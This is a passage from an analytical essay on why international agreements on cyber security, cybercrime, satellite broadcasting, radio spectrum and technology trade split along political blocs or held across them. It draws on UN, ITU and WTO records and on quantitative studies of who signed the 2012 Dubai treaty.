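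Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* observes that Cuba was the only objector to publish its reasons for resisting a reference to self-defence. Cuba was still making a similar case in 2025, telling the UN that applying humanitarian law would tacitly accept armed conflict in cyberspace. Markoff called the choice between peace and discussing lawful responses a "false dichotomy" and concluded that the objectors thought their states could act without limits. That conclusion does not follow, because a country with weak cyber forces could reasonably fear that stronger ones would cite self-defence to retaliate on doubtful evidence. However, leaving humanitarian law out of a report does not protect civilian services such as hospitals from hackers.

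The group's chair later told the United Nations that members had also disagreed about what should happen next. Henriksen argues in *The end of the road for the UN GGE process* that strategy and ideology mattered as much as law, and the chair's account fits this argument.

### Two rival groups, then one permanent forum

Each side then asked the General Assembly for the process it preferred, and in 2018 the Assembly created both. Russia's resolution set up a working group open to every UN member. A resolution backed by the United States set up another group of 25 experts. Both groups adopted reports by consensus in 2021, the open group in March and the experts in May, though they could easily have produced rival sets of rules.

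The open group's report mattered more politically because states that had never had a seat among the experts could now negotiate, and they endorsed the eleven norms. The experts' report added guidance on how to apply each norm. Neither report settled whether the world needed a treaty, which is partly why everyone could accept them.

A second open group worked from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. In May 2024 it opened a directory of national contact points, which Russia had proposed. Russia and France proposed competing resolutions on a permanent forum. According to Pavlova and colleagues, most states voted for both, even though the texts partly contradicted each other. These governments seem to have cared more about having a forum than about whose proposal it followed.

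On 11 July 2025 the group agreed by consensus to create a single permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which would also decide by consensus. The United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025) records governments' objections to the deal. Russia maintained that the new body should develop binding rules and rejected the "automatic and unconditional" application of existing law. The United States dissociated itself from references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. Egypt, the Arab Group and Brazil regretted that the new body would have no separate group on international law. Australia was disappointed that the agreed report's paragraph on international law omitted human rights.

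Arab states therefore stood closer to Western states than to Russia on international law. But Egypt added that its interest in existing law did not rule out a binding instrument. Pavlova and colleagues report that China had the group delete a paragraph making states responsible for proxies, such as hacking groups, that operate from their territory. Without such a rule, a government can more easily deny responsibility for an attack by hackers it tolerates or directs.

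### How the Global Mechanism has begun

The mechanism held a two-day organisational session in March 2026. Russia and a few supporters tried to reopen points settled in 2025, including the participation of outside organisations. They also resisted appointing officials to lead the thematic groups, but the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, appointed them on her own authority.

UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* summarises the mechanism's first full meeting, held in New York from 20 to 24 July. Delegates adopted the agenda without objection. Australia and Egypt will lead a group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead another on building countries' capacity to protect it. Nicaragua and Venezuela complained that all members should have chosen the leaders.

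Delegations again disagreed most sharply over the participation of outside organisations. Under the 2025 deal a government can object to an organisation's accreditation, and governments had done so for several applicants. Canada, Norway and Italy were among those that raised the issue. Some delegations replied that the agreed rules allow objections and keep politics out of the discussions. In November López was still circulating questions to prepare for the thematic groups, so the mechanism has so far led to procedural work and debate but no new commitments.

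The legal question that divided the experts in 2017 remains open. By October 2026, only 37 states had published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026).

### The Budapest Convention and the vote for a UN treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more member countries than the European Union, opened the Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001, long before the UN wrote its own cybercrime treaty. Parties to the convention criminalise the same acts, such as hacking and computer fraud, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help with each other's investigations. By August 2026, 82 countries had joined, including the United States, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN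 for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

Russia helped to draft the convention but never signed it. It objected to Article 32, which lets police obtain data stored in another member country without asking that country's government, if someone with the legal authority to disclose the data agrees. Alexander Seger, who ran the secretariat of the convention's committee, argues in Just Security that Russia's real reasons were that it wanted to control information and had little interest in effective cooperation. Seger is obviously loyal to the convention, but he points out that ministers of the G8, which then included Russia, had agreed on the same provision in Moscow in 1999.

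Russia's other argument, that most countries had played no part in writing the Budapest Convention, was better and won over many non-aligned countries. European states had negotiated the convention with a few others, such as the United States, Canada and Japan, and any other country could join only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it. The complaint was fair, although Russia was an odd state to lead it because it had taken part in the negotiations.

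After a UN expert group had discussed the need for a treaty for years without agreement, Russia took the matter to the General Assembly. The UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019) records that the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations. The supporters were only about 41% of the UN's members, but they had a majority because abstentions don't count. Before the vote, an American diplomat quoted by Udayavani said there was "no consensus among member states" on the need for a new treaty.

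### The dispute over scope and safeguards

Substantive negotiations began in early 2022, four days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia's draft covered almost any offence that involved technology, including incitement to "subversive" or "extremist" activities. China, Iran and India also wanted the treaty to cover such incitement. Western states wanted a short list of computer crimes, because a treaty that covered extremism could oblige them to help other governments prosecute their critics.

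The final list of crimes is short, covering hacking, interference with data and systems, online fraud, child sexual abuse material, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and a few related crimes. But the treaty also lets governments ask each other for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years. A country where insulting the president carries such a sentence could therefore ask another government for a critic's emails.

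The treaty includes human rights safeguards. It forbids any interpretation that would permit the suppression of human rights, and a state may refuse a request that it believes targets someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. On the last day of negotiations, Iran, with Russian support, tried to have some safeguards removed by vote but lost. Human rights groups and technology companies still think the protections are too weak for the treaty's broad surveillance powers. CEPA, an American policy institute, reported that more than 40 governments, including the United States, had warned that states could misuse the treaty for repression at home and abroad.

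The critics have the stronger argument when the government asked for the evidence is itself repressive. A government's right to refuse protects a dissident whose data is in Norway, but it does little if the data is in a country friendly to the government pursuing them.

### Why Western states helped to finish it

The UN committee adopted the text by consensus in August 2024, and the General Assembly did the same on 24 December. The United States joined the consensus both times. Pavlova and colleagues describe the Western decision as "compromise and appeasement" and attribute the final deal more to fatigue than to real agreement. Fatigue helps explain the timing of the deal, but not its close resemblance to the Budapest Convention.

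The voting rule better explains why Western states and their partners took part. A simple majority had been enough to start the negotiations, but the committee's rules required two-thirds of those voting to settle any disputed point of substance. These states could therefore block Russia's list of crimes by taking part, and without them Russia's draft would have been the obvious basis for the treaty. Ukraine, however, stayed out for political reasons.

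Western states also had a good alternative to a UN treaty, since the Budapest Convention would continue whatever happened at the UN. The negotiations led many more countries to sign up to the older treaty, because those that had been reluctant to take sides by joining now saw membership as a practical choice. In Dubai, by contrast, Western governments faced late additions that a simple majority could pass, and they had no treaty of their own to copy into the text.

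Many developing countries had come for training and access to evidence, and they have reason to worry about both. Much of the world's electronic evidence is in the United States, which has cut funding for some cyber training and seems unlikely to join.

### Signatures, ratifications and the next fight

The UN cybercrime convention received 72 signatures at the ceremony in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025. Observers had expected about 30, according to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*. Russia and China signed, but so did Britain, Australia, the European Union and 13 of its member states. The United States, Canada, Japan and India did not.

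Signing seemed to have stalled by the following spring, but it then picked up. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 19 new signatures between June and September 2026, including those of Germany, Canada, Indonesia and India (Verdragenbank, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). By 4 December there were 96 signatures, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026), but the United States had still not signed.

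Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the treaty, which enters into force ninety days after the fortieth ratification. Russia has not ratified it, but Meduza reported in August that the Russian parliament would receive the treaty by the end of the year and that Russia planned to attach reservations.

The treaty gives governments ways to press each other, but it provides for no penalties or inspections. Its members will review how each country carries it out, in a process meant to encourage cooperation. If negotiation and arbitration fail to settle a dispute, it can go to the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of that clause when it joins. All three states that have ratified the treaty opted out. Qatar also rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images.

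Even the review is in doubt, because in January 2026 governments failed to agree on rules for the conference of member states that will run it. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) traces the deadlock mainly to disputes over the role of civil society. Governments disagreed about how long accreditation should last, when outside groups could speak, and whether they could mention particular countries. These rules matter because outside groups are likely to report abuses that governments would rather ignore.

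Russia is trying again to add the crimes it failed to get into the convention. As part of the 2024 compromise, governments agreed to negotiate a protocol on additional offences, and they will meet to discuss it in January 2027. Russia's proposal covers extremism, some historical content and the criminal use of AI, with a catch-all clause for other harmful acts. China wants to criminalise the intentional use of AI to spread false information. The European Union and Britain want evidence of a gap in existing law first, and New Zealand argues that a new technology does not by itself justify new treaty obligations. The convention must have at least 60 members before they can consider a protocol for adoption.

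## Radio frequencies and technology trade: agreements that held across blocs

Governments that disagreed over news, domain names and cyber security continued to share out radio frequencies, and in the 1990s many of them abolished their tariffs on computers. Identifying what caused the disagreements requires comparing them with these agreements, because a feature found in every failure may be just as common among the successes.

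### How states share the spectrum

Two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other's signals if they are close enough. States prevent this through the ITU's Radio Regulations, which members revise every three to four years, as Loo (2018), an ITU official, explains. The central table in the Regulations divides the spectrum into bands and lists the services, such as broadcasting or aviation, that may use each one. Governments then license their own users within those bands.

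Satellites need a further procedure because one satellite can cover dozens of countries. A company cannot apply to the ITU itself, so its government files for it. In Britain the communications regulator does this, under Ofcom's *Procedures for the Management of Satellite Filings*. SatNews (2026), a trade publication, divides the process into four steps:

1. The government sends the ITU a general description of the planned satellite.
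2. If the satellite might interfere with others, the government negotiates with the states concerned.
3. The government sends the final technical details to the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, which checks them against the frequency table and makes sure that the negotiations are complete.
4. If everything is in order, the Bureau records the frequencies in the Master International Frequency Register.

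The entry gives the satellite international recognition and protection, so later users must avoid interfering with it. The ITU issues no licences and cannot switch a satellite off, but a state that ignores the table harms its own services. If a country moved its airport radars to a band its neighbours used for television, television signals would disrupt the radars, and the country would have no right to demand that the neighbours stop. The country would also need specially built equipment.

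This restrains a state that wants its own signal to get through, but not one that wants to block somebody else's. The Soviet Union jammed Western shortwave radio for decades while taking part in the ITU's conferences.

### Cold War rivals and the quarrel over orbits

Apart from jamming, both superpowers kept to the system. An American and a Soviet official were among the five vice-chairmen of the ITU's 1977 conference on satellite broadcasting, and a Czechoslovak led its technical committee with a Canadian deputy. Two years later, 142 nations attended a conference on a general revision of the Radio Regulations, according to Hart's *A Review of WARC-79 and Its Implications*.

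Countries still fought over who got which frequencies and orbital positions, especially in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite matches the Earth's rotation and appears to stay still. Room there is limited because satellites too close together on the same frequencies interfere with each other. The ordinary procedure favours whoever files first, and developing countries feared that the best positions would be gone before they could launch anything.

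Some equatorial countries went further and claimed the stretch of orbit above them as their own territory. At the 1977 conference they argued that satellites needed their agreement to operate there. Other delegations replied that sovereignty was not on the agenda, and the conference noted both views without discussing them. The Government of Canada (1979) still listed the claim as unsettled and under discussion in the UN's committee on outer space.

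ITU members responded better to the wider complaint about access by drawing up plans for some bands that reserved frequencies and orbital positions for countries not yet ready to use them. ITU's *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination* (2024) still separates this approach, which aims at equitable access, from another that aims at efficient use. The dispute was as real as the one over domain names, but many states can divide orbital positions among themselves, which they cannot do with the single root zone.

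### The 1977 plan for satellite television

By the 1970s engineers expected satellites to send television straight to home dishes. The ITU brought together 660 delegates from 111 countries in Geneva to plan for this, according to *The World Broadcasting Satellite Conference has completed its work* (1977), a report in the ITU's journal. *The Broadcasting-satellite Conference*, by the conference's Danish chairman, Lønberg (1977), is the fullest account. He naturally presents the conference as a success, but he admits that it nearly ran out of time.

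Governments had asked for more channels than the orbit could hold. The planners used computers to test two plans, one based on the full requests and one that gave each country, or each region of a large country, four or five channels. The first plan did not work, so the delegates began what Lønberg calls the "painful procedure" of cutting requests. An Iranian vice-chairman mediated the hardest cases. The delegates had to drop most of the "superbeams", which would have covered several countries at once.

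The blocs even made the planning easier. Eight western European countries agreed to share one orbital position and six communist countries agreed to share another, which removed much of the difficulty in Europe, the most crowded region. The delegates also made exceptions for strongly held preferences, letting the Nordic countries keep a common beam and giving the Vatican a channel covering most of Italy. Countries that had not come to Geneva received channels on the same basis as their neighbours.

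Under the plan, each country would broadcast to its own territory, and a state could deliberately cover another country only with that country's agreement. The conference ended without holding a vote, and every accredited delegation signed.

But the detailed plan left out the Americas. Most countries there did not want fixed assignments yet, and the United States spoke for them, arguing that states should agree on general principles and consult each other as systems developed. The countries of the Americas adopted their own plan in 1983, as ITU's *Resolution 506 (Rev.WRC-97)* (1997) records. So in 1977 the United States, which had the strongest satellite industry, could sign without accepting a fixed plan for itself.

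### The 1982 vote on consent

Governments had meanwhile spent more than a decade in the UN's outer space committee discussing broadcasters' obligations to the countries that received their programmes. Hagelin (1981) pointed out in *Prior Consent* that post and telephone calls entered a country through national gateways, which direct satellite broadcasting would bypass.

The Soviet Union took the hardest line on direct satellite broadcasting. Its 1972 draft treaty, described in *DBS Under FCC and International Regulation* (Larsen, Feitshans and colleagues, 1984), required the receiving state's express consent. It also made six kinds of broadcast illegal, including any that undermined local culture or misinformed the public, and let states use whatever means they had against illegal broadcasts. Developing countries worried more about advertising and cultural dominance, the complaint behind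 the new information order. Jakhu argued in *Direct Broadcasting Via Satellite and a New Information Order* (1981) that leaving the technology unregulated would enormously increase existing inequalities.

The United States was willing to notify and consult a receiving state, but not to wait for its consent. An American delegate said that a consent requirement "would violate our own obligations toward both the broadcasters and the intended audience".

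By 1981 the two sides had agreed on seven of the ten principles under discussion, and twelve countries, most of them developing, had proposed dropping the sections on programme content and unlawful broadcasts. Under the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982), a broadcasting state is to notify the receiving states and consult any that ask. The service may then begin only on the basis of "agreements and/or arrangements", the condition the Americans had refused.

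The sponsors put the text to a vote on 10 December 1982. The UN General Assembly's *100th plenary meeting* (1982) records 107 votes in favour, 13 against and 13 abstentions. The United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Denmark, Norway, Iceland and Israel voted against. The Soviet bloc and nearly all the developing countries present voted in favour. Canada and Sweden, whose earlier draft had supplied much of the compromise, abstained.

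| | 1977 plan | 1982 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Which country uses which channel and orbital position | Whether a broadcaster needs the receiving state's consent |
| Forum | ITU conference | UN General Assembly |
| Decision | No vote; all delegations signed | 107 to 13, with 13 abstentions |
| Legal force | Binding treaty | Recommendation |
| United States | Signed; detailed plan excluded the Americas | Voted against |

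Western governments thus signed the binding text and opposed or abstained on the nonbinding one, so fear of legal obligation cannot explain the split. The practical effect of a consent rule does not explain it well either, since the 1977 plan already contained one. Britain had argued in the outer space committee that the ITU's rules amounted to prior consent and made a further rule unnecessary. Other governments answered that technical rules left the political and legal questions open. They evidently wanted states to acknowledge the principle that a government may decide which foreign broadcasts reach its people. Most Western governments accepted that limit only as a way to prevent interference.

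The procedure also differed, which limits the comparison. France told the Assembly that it could have accepted the text with reservations but abstained because the sponsors had forced a vote. The United States also complained about the break with consensus, although it would presumably have opposed a consent rule anyway.

Neither the 1977 plan nor the 1982 principles controlled satellite television for long. From 1989, Luxembourg's Astra satellites broadcast to homes across western Europe on frequencies outside the plan, and governments never turned the principles into a treaty.

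### The Information Technology Agreement and its threshold

Countries negotiating a tariff cut have to worry about those that stay out. Under the most-favoured-nation rule of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a member that lowers a tariff for one member must normally lower it for all. A member could therefore keep its own tariffs on computers and still sell computers duty-free to members that had abolished theirs.

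The Information Technology Agreement dealt with this by requiring a critical mass, meaning that it would take effect only once its participants accounted for a set share of world trade. The threshold was approximately 90%, mainly because the Europeans insisted on it, according to SUNS (1997), a trade news service. The WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996), issued in Singapore, names fourteen parties, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia, Turkey and the European Communities, which counted as one. The fourteen accounted for "well over 80 per cent" of the trade.

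If the deal had taken effect with 60% of world trade, producers in the countries outside it, with the other 40%, would have gained free access to the participants' markets while their governments gave nothing in return. At 90%, outsiders have only a tenth of the trade, so the participants give up little by letting them benefit. Because the threshold is based on share of trade rather than number of countries, small states cannot bring the agreement into force without the big producers, however many of them join, and no single small state can hold it up. The UN cybercrime convention, by contrast, will enter into force after forty ratifications, whichever countries they come from.

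By April 1997 the participants had approved 25 schedules, which list each party's tariff commitments. The schedules covered more than 92% of trade in information technology products, according to the *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration on Trade* (1997). The first cuts followed on 1 July, and most tariffs on the listed products were due to end by 2000.

Governments had reasons to join besides reciprocity, such as making computers cheaper at home by abolishing tariffs. Malaysia was courting American technology firms for a new business corridor and, in SUNS's view, was joining to avoid sending them a "wrong signal". An Irish government statement to parliament (Oireachtas, 1997) described the agreement as "driven by industry itself". In the UNESCO dispute, by contrast, many large media companies campaigned against the information order. The agreement's participants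 now include China and Russia. There are 82 in all, with about 97% of the trade, according to *Information Technology Agreement*, a page by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT.

Extending the agreement was harder. In July 2015 negotiators settled a list of 201 more products but were still short of a critical mass, and they did not conclude the deal until December. China had asked for a clause suspending the expansion if membership later fell below the threshold. The American technology policy institute ITIF (2016) found China's behaviour hard to understand, given how much it had gained from the first agreement. The request itself seems less strange, because it would have kept the protection against outsiders that the Europeans had demanded in 1996.

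### The telecommunications agreement and its enforcement

WTO members also negotiated over telephone and data services, which state monopolies had long provided. Noam and Drake's *The 1997 WTO Agreement on Telecommunications* describes the February 1997 result as 55 national schedules, representing 69 governments, within the WTO's existing agreement on services rather than a new treaty. Each government stated how far and when it would open its market. Tuthill's *The GATS and new rules for regulators* (1997) counts 25 governments that promised competition in public telephone services from a future date. Many were developing countries that wanted an international commitment to keep their reforms on time.

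The Reference Paper, a common text, set rules for regulators and for any "major supplier", meaning a company that can dictate terms because, for example, it owns the only local network. A government could adopt the paper in full, change it or leave it out.

The WTO agreement on basic telecommunications had no fixed percentage to reach, but its success still depended on critical mass. At the first deadline, in April 1996, American companies thought the offers from important countries were too weak, and the United States walked out. Ten months later, the number of governments making offers had risen from 48 to 69. ITCILO's *The WTO Negotiations on Basic Telecommunications* reports that the number adopting the Reference Paper, in full or with small changes, rose from 31 to 57.

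The walkout resembled the American refusals in the internet disputes but produced a better agreement, probably because the United States wanted access to foreign telephone markets, which only other governments could grant. In Tunis and Dubai, it was defending arrangements it already had.

Members can enforce both agreements through the WTO's dispute system, because the commitments are part of their WTO schedules. A government can bring a complaint to a panel if it thinks another has broken its commitments. If the panel agrees and the other government still does not comply, the complainant can get permission to raise tariffs against it. In 2004 a panel found that Mexico had let its dominant telephone company charge American carriers too much for completing calls, and Mexico changed its rules. In 2010 another panel ruled against European duties on some flat screens, set-top boxes and multifunction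 printers. None of the texts that split the blocs gave complainants a comparable remedy.

### Common features and recent strains

The agreements dealt with channels, tariffs and market access, which governments could divide or exchange. The states with the most to contribute took part, and those with special difficulties could get different terms, as the Americas did in 1977 and many developing countries did in 1997. A state that broke the rules risked losing something it valued, such as clear reception or access to a market. But these features may not be the only reason the agreements held. Governments may have brought mainly manageable subjects to these bodies, in which case a similar design would help less with a subject like censorship.

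The trade agreements now give less protection than they once did. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. When panels ruled in 2023 against India's tariffs on mobile phones and other equipment, India kept the rulings from taking effect by appealing to the body, which had no members to hear the case. In early 2025 the United States put extra duties on nearly all imports from China, including electronics covered by the Information Technology Agreement.

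New agreements have also become harder to bring into the WTO. A group of members negotiated rules on electronic commerce, but adding a text to the WTO's legal framework requires the consensus of all members. In March, industry groups complained in a letter, DIGITALEUROPE's *Delivering on digital trade at MC14* (2026), that members had still not reached consensus. The tariff and telephone deals had avoided this requirement because each participant changed only its own schedule.

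The main strain on radio agreements comes from states that interfere with signals on purpose. In March 2025 the ITU and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping jointly warned about the jamming and faking of satellite navigation signals, which had become common near war zones. The old argument over whether satellite services need a country's consent has also returned. Iran complained to the ITU that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, was operating in the country without permission. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board sided with Iran and asked the United States and Norway, the governments linked to the service's filings, to have the terminals disabled. In 2025 Iranians were still using the terminals to get around their government's internet shutdowns.

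## Why the splits followed bloc lines: five explanations tested

The table compares the main cases on the four questions set out at the start.

| Case | Main demand | Who held the advantage | How governments decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News flows at UNESCO, 1976–85 | A new information order and aid for media | Western news agencies and funders | Mostly consensus | The US, Britain and Singapore left; aid stayed small |
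| Consent to satellite broadcasts, 1972–82 | A veto for the receiving state | Western broadcasters | Majority vote, 107 to 13 | No treaty |
| Domain names in Tunis, 2005 | A say for governments over the root zone | The US, through its contract | Consensus | A yearly forum; "enhanced cooperation" never defined |
| End of the ICANN contract, 2014–16 | An end to the American role | The US | American decision, on American conditions | ICANN took over without a treaty |
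| Dubai, 2012 | Treaty rules reaching the internet | States content with the 1988 treaty | Majority vote at the end | 89 signed, 55 did not |
| UN cyber security talks, 1998–2026 | A binding treaty | States with strong cyber forces | Consensus on reports, votes on who should write them | Voluntary norms and a permanent forum |
| UN cybercrime treaty, 2019–26 | A treaty that included speech crimes | Members of the Budapest Convention | Majority to start, two-thirds on disputes, consensus at the end | A text close to Budapest, not yet in force |
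| Radio frequencies | Shares of the spectrum | Early users | Usually consensus | Rules that held across blocs |
| Satellite television plan, 1977 | Reserved channels for each country | Countries with satellite industries | No vote | Every accredited delegation signed |
| Tariffs on computers, 1996–97 | Duty-free trade | Nobody could get it alone | Threshold of about 90% of trade | 82 participants |
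| Telephone markets, 1997 | Access to foreign markets | National telephone monopolies | Each government made its own offer | Enforceable commitments |

In every disputed case the United States held the advantage or shared it with its allies. Most of the states demanding change were authoritarian, poor or both. Almost any explanation based on power, politics or wealth therefore fits the general pattern. Choosing between them requires cases and countries for which they predict different results.

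### Conflict over who gains

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The political scientist Stephen Krasner (1991), in *Life on the Pareto Frontier*, argued that disputes over global communications are mostly about which point on the frontier to choose. Both sides would gain from an agreement, but each possible agreement favours one of them, and the more powerful side usually gets its way. States created common rules for radio frequencies, where none of them could secure clear reception alone, but not for broadcasting across borders, where powerful states didn't need the cooperation of weaker ones.

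In a simple game that illustrates this, an incumbent and a challenger each name rule A or rule B, and they agree only if they name the same one.

| | Incumbent gets | Challenger gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 4 | 2 |
| Rule B | 2 | 4 |
| No agreement | 1 | 1 |

Either rule is stable once both sides have accepted it. Under rule A, the challenger gets 2 and would prefer 4, but it gets only 1 if it holds out alone. The incumbent is in the same position under rule B.

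They can still fail to agree if each holds out in the hope that the other will give way. In one equilibrium of the game, each side insists on its favourite rule three times out of four. The two then name the same rule only three times in eight, and each gets 1.75 on average, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's rule. So a negotiation can collapse even though both sides would have preferred either rule to no agreement.

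Now suppose the incumbent can get 3 without an agreement. It will refuse rule B, which gives it 2. Rule A gives it 4 and gives the challenger 2, which is more than the 1 the challenger would get without an agreement, so rule A is the only rule both will accept. Tunis ended roughly this way, as the American contract stayed in place and the forum had no power over it.

If the challenger can also get 3 without an agreement, it will refuse rule A for the same reason the incumbent refuses rule B. Neither rule is adopted, so the two sides split.

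Side payments can help in intermediate cases. Suppose the incumbent can get 3 alone and the challenger 2.5, perhaps because the challenger has the votes to pass its own text. The challenger will reject rule A, but the incumbent can pay the challenger between 0.5 and 1 to accept it without ending up worse off than it would be alone. The Western offer of media aid in Nairobi in 1976 was a side payment of this kind. When both can get 3 alone, no payment can make both better off, because either rule is worth 6 in total and they can already get that much without agreeing.

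How well the incumbent could do without an agreement did seem to matter in practice. The United States kept its root zone contract as long as it lost little by refusing to change, but it returned to the telephone talks because it needed access to foreign markets.

Smaller states could also easily hold off on signing in Dubai because, as Ermert noted, countries such as Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia could stick to the old treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Who rules the Internet?* (2012) counted 21 delegations that said they would not sign and 34 that were undecided. These add up to the 55 that did not sign, so most of the non-signers were at first undecided.

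But the final text in Dubai was close to rule A, and the United States still refused it. The game is consistent with that refusal if accepting the treaty would have weakened the American position at later conferences. This is plausible, but it means choosing the payoffs after seeing the result, and with enough freedom to do that, the game can be made to fit any outcome. The game also has only two players, so it cannot explain why South Korea, an American ally, signed the same treaty as Russia.

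### Political regime and control of content

In *Authority conflicts in internet governance*, Flonk, Jachtenfuchs and Obendiek (2020) trace the disputes to two opposed views of the internet. What they call liberals see it as an opportunity and want companies, engineers and civil society to run most of it, while states provide security and enforce hard rules when needed. Sovereigntists see it as a threat to domestic values and stability, and want governments to control it at home and negotiate over it as equals at the UN.

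The three scholars examined the Tunis summit, the Dubai conference, the 2017 expert group and the dispute over the Budapest Convention. They found the same two camps in each, over more than fifteen years and on very different subjects. They judged that only the Dubai conference led to fragmentation, with two sets of rules in force side by side.

This explanation works best for disputes over content. The Soviet draft on satellite broadcasts and Russia's list of extremist crimes would both have required other states to recognise a government's right to decide what its people could see or say. A democracy can hardly trade away that principle as it might trade shares of the spectrum.

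This explanation works less well for domain names. Brazil and South Africa, both democracies, challenged the American role alongside China, and the European Union briefly did so too. Flonk and colleagues acknowledge that there was less conflict over norms in Tunis, which they attribute to how few people outside rich countries were online. Their sovereigntist camp also combines governments that want to control content with developing countries that mainly want a greater say. The Dutch government's scientific council, WRR (2015), draws the same distinction, noting that India and Brazil dispute American leadership of the internet but are much more attached to freedom of expression than China and Russia are.

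The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. Flonk and colleagues picked moments of intense conflict, so they can show that the same camps form when states quarrel, but not how often these states agree. The superpowers both took part in the 1977 satellite plan, and China and Russia later joined the tariff agreement. Governments with different regimes can evidently still agree to divide up satellite channels or cut tariffs.

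Even on cyber security, the camps were looser than they look. In a General Assembly committee in 2018, 139 states voted for the American resolution to create a new expert group, and 109 voted for the Russian resolution to create an open group. The UN has 193 members, so at least 55 voted for both. Flonk and colleagues thought it too early to say whether the two groups would cause a permanent division. Governments agreed on a single forum in 2025, so the division did not last.

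*The battle for the internet*, published in an Australian policy institute's The Strategist, takes a more pessimistic view, arguing that China and Russia have made significant inroads at the UN. It cites the cybercrime treaty and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital policy. The treaty's broad rules on sharing evidence support this argument, but its list of crimes does not, because that list is close to the one Western states wanted.

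### What the Dubai signatures show

Dubai provides the best data for comparing the explanations, because 144 delegations had to decide whether to sign the same text. Hulvey (2022), in *Cyber Sovereignty*, used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic of a country changes the odds of its signing if the others stay the same. She measured ideology with an existing estimate of how far each state's votes in the General Assembly are from those of the United States, and also divided the states into three groups by this distance.

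| Distance from American votes at the UN | Signed | Did not sign | Share that signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest ("liberal") | 7 | 42 | 14% |
| Middle ("independent") | 35 | 9 | 80% |
| Furthest ("statist") | 47 | 2 | 96% |

In the regression, states were more likely to sign if they voted less like the United States, belonged to the Group of 77 or had fewer people online. Exports to China, defence agreements with the United States and reliance on Google for evidence in criminal investigations made no clear difference. Saudi Arabia, for example, signed despite depending heavily on American military help.

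Bader's *To Sign or Not to Sign* (2019), a separate quantitative study, reached similar results. Domestic political structures at odds with American liberalism, together with the uneven spread of information technology, best explained which states adopted the new rules. Security and trade ties had no effect. American aid moved autocracies, but not democracies, towards the American position.

These studies are good evidence that Washington and Beijing did not simply buy or bully their supporters, but weaker evidence about why those states took the sides they did. UN votes already reflect bloc loyalty, so using them to explain a bloc split is nearly circular. The labels are also misleading, because the middle of the scale depends on how other states vote. Hulvey's "liberal" group therefore includes Russia, which had proposed the internet chapter in Dubai.

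Many states also did not decide separately whether to sign. EU members negotiated together, and the 26 that could sign made up nearly half of the refusals. The African states had a common position too. A regression that treats each state as an independent observation will look more precise than it is.

Hulvey also concludes that China won support by presenting the treaty as a defence of sovereignty. She shows that China argued for the rights of states on 12 December and that African delegations proposed their clause on access the next day. But Pepper and Sharp trace this clause to Sudan and Cuba. The regression cannot show whether Hulvey is right, because it does not measure which governments China persuaded. States that already distrusted the existing system might have signed even if China had not argued for the treaty.

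Hulvey's later paper, *Polarizing the United Nations* (2023), again suggests that the message of sovereignty appeals widely, but finds that it polarised states at the UN. Hulvey reports that an experiment pointed to China's image, rather than the idea of sovereignty, as the cause of the backlash among liberal states. If so, the same proposal might split the membership less coming from Brazil or Kenya.

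### The undecided states

Averages hide the countries that could have gone either way. The thirty swing states that Maurer and Morgus identified, in the study that New America summarises, came from 54 candidates with a "mixed political orientation" and fall into three groups:

- Thirteen had refused to sign although they belonged to neither the EU nor the OECD. They included India, Kenya, Colombia, Mongolia and Belarus.
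- Five had signed although they belonged to the OECD or to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promise to support a free internet. They were Mexico, South Korea, Turkey, Ghana and Tunisia.
- Twelve more had signed and ranked in the top fifteen on at least six of the study's twelve indicators. They included Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and South Africa.

The list allows a rough test of the rule that EU and OECD members would refuse the treaty and everyone else would sign. At least 16 of the rule's 144 predictions are wrong. The errors are the thirteen countries outside both groups that refused, plus Mexico, South Korea and Turkey, which are OECD members that signed. That is a good record for such a crude rule, but India, Mexico and South Korea are among the errors, and their choices matter far more to a network treaty than those of most countries the rule gets right.

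Morgus, Wollbright and Sherman updated the exercise in *The Digital Deciders* (2018) and argued that the internet's future would depend at least as much on politics inside the undecided states as on diplomacy. Their appendix, *Digital Deciders Methodology*, puts a state in the "sovereign and controlled" group if Freedom House rates it not free and the Economist Intelligence Unit rates it authoritarian. Only 27 states are in this group, though the method sorts the poorest and smallest countries separately, and some of those are authoritarian too. Even if all 27 had signed in Dubai, they would have supplied fewer than a third of the 89 signatures.

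New America's *Internet Realities Watch, vol. 1* suggested that the fifty undecided states were looking to world powers for guidance. The studies of Dubai give this little support, since ties to either power had little effect. It seems more likely that these governments judged each proposal by what it would do for them, which would also explain why so many voted for both resolutions in 2018.

### Rich and poor states

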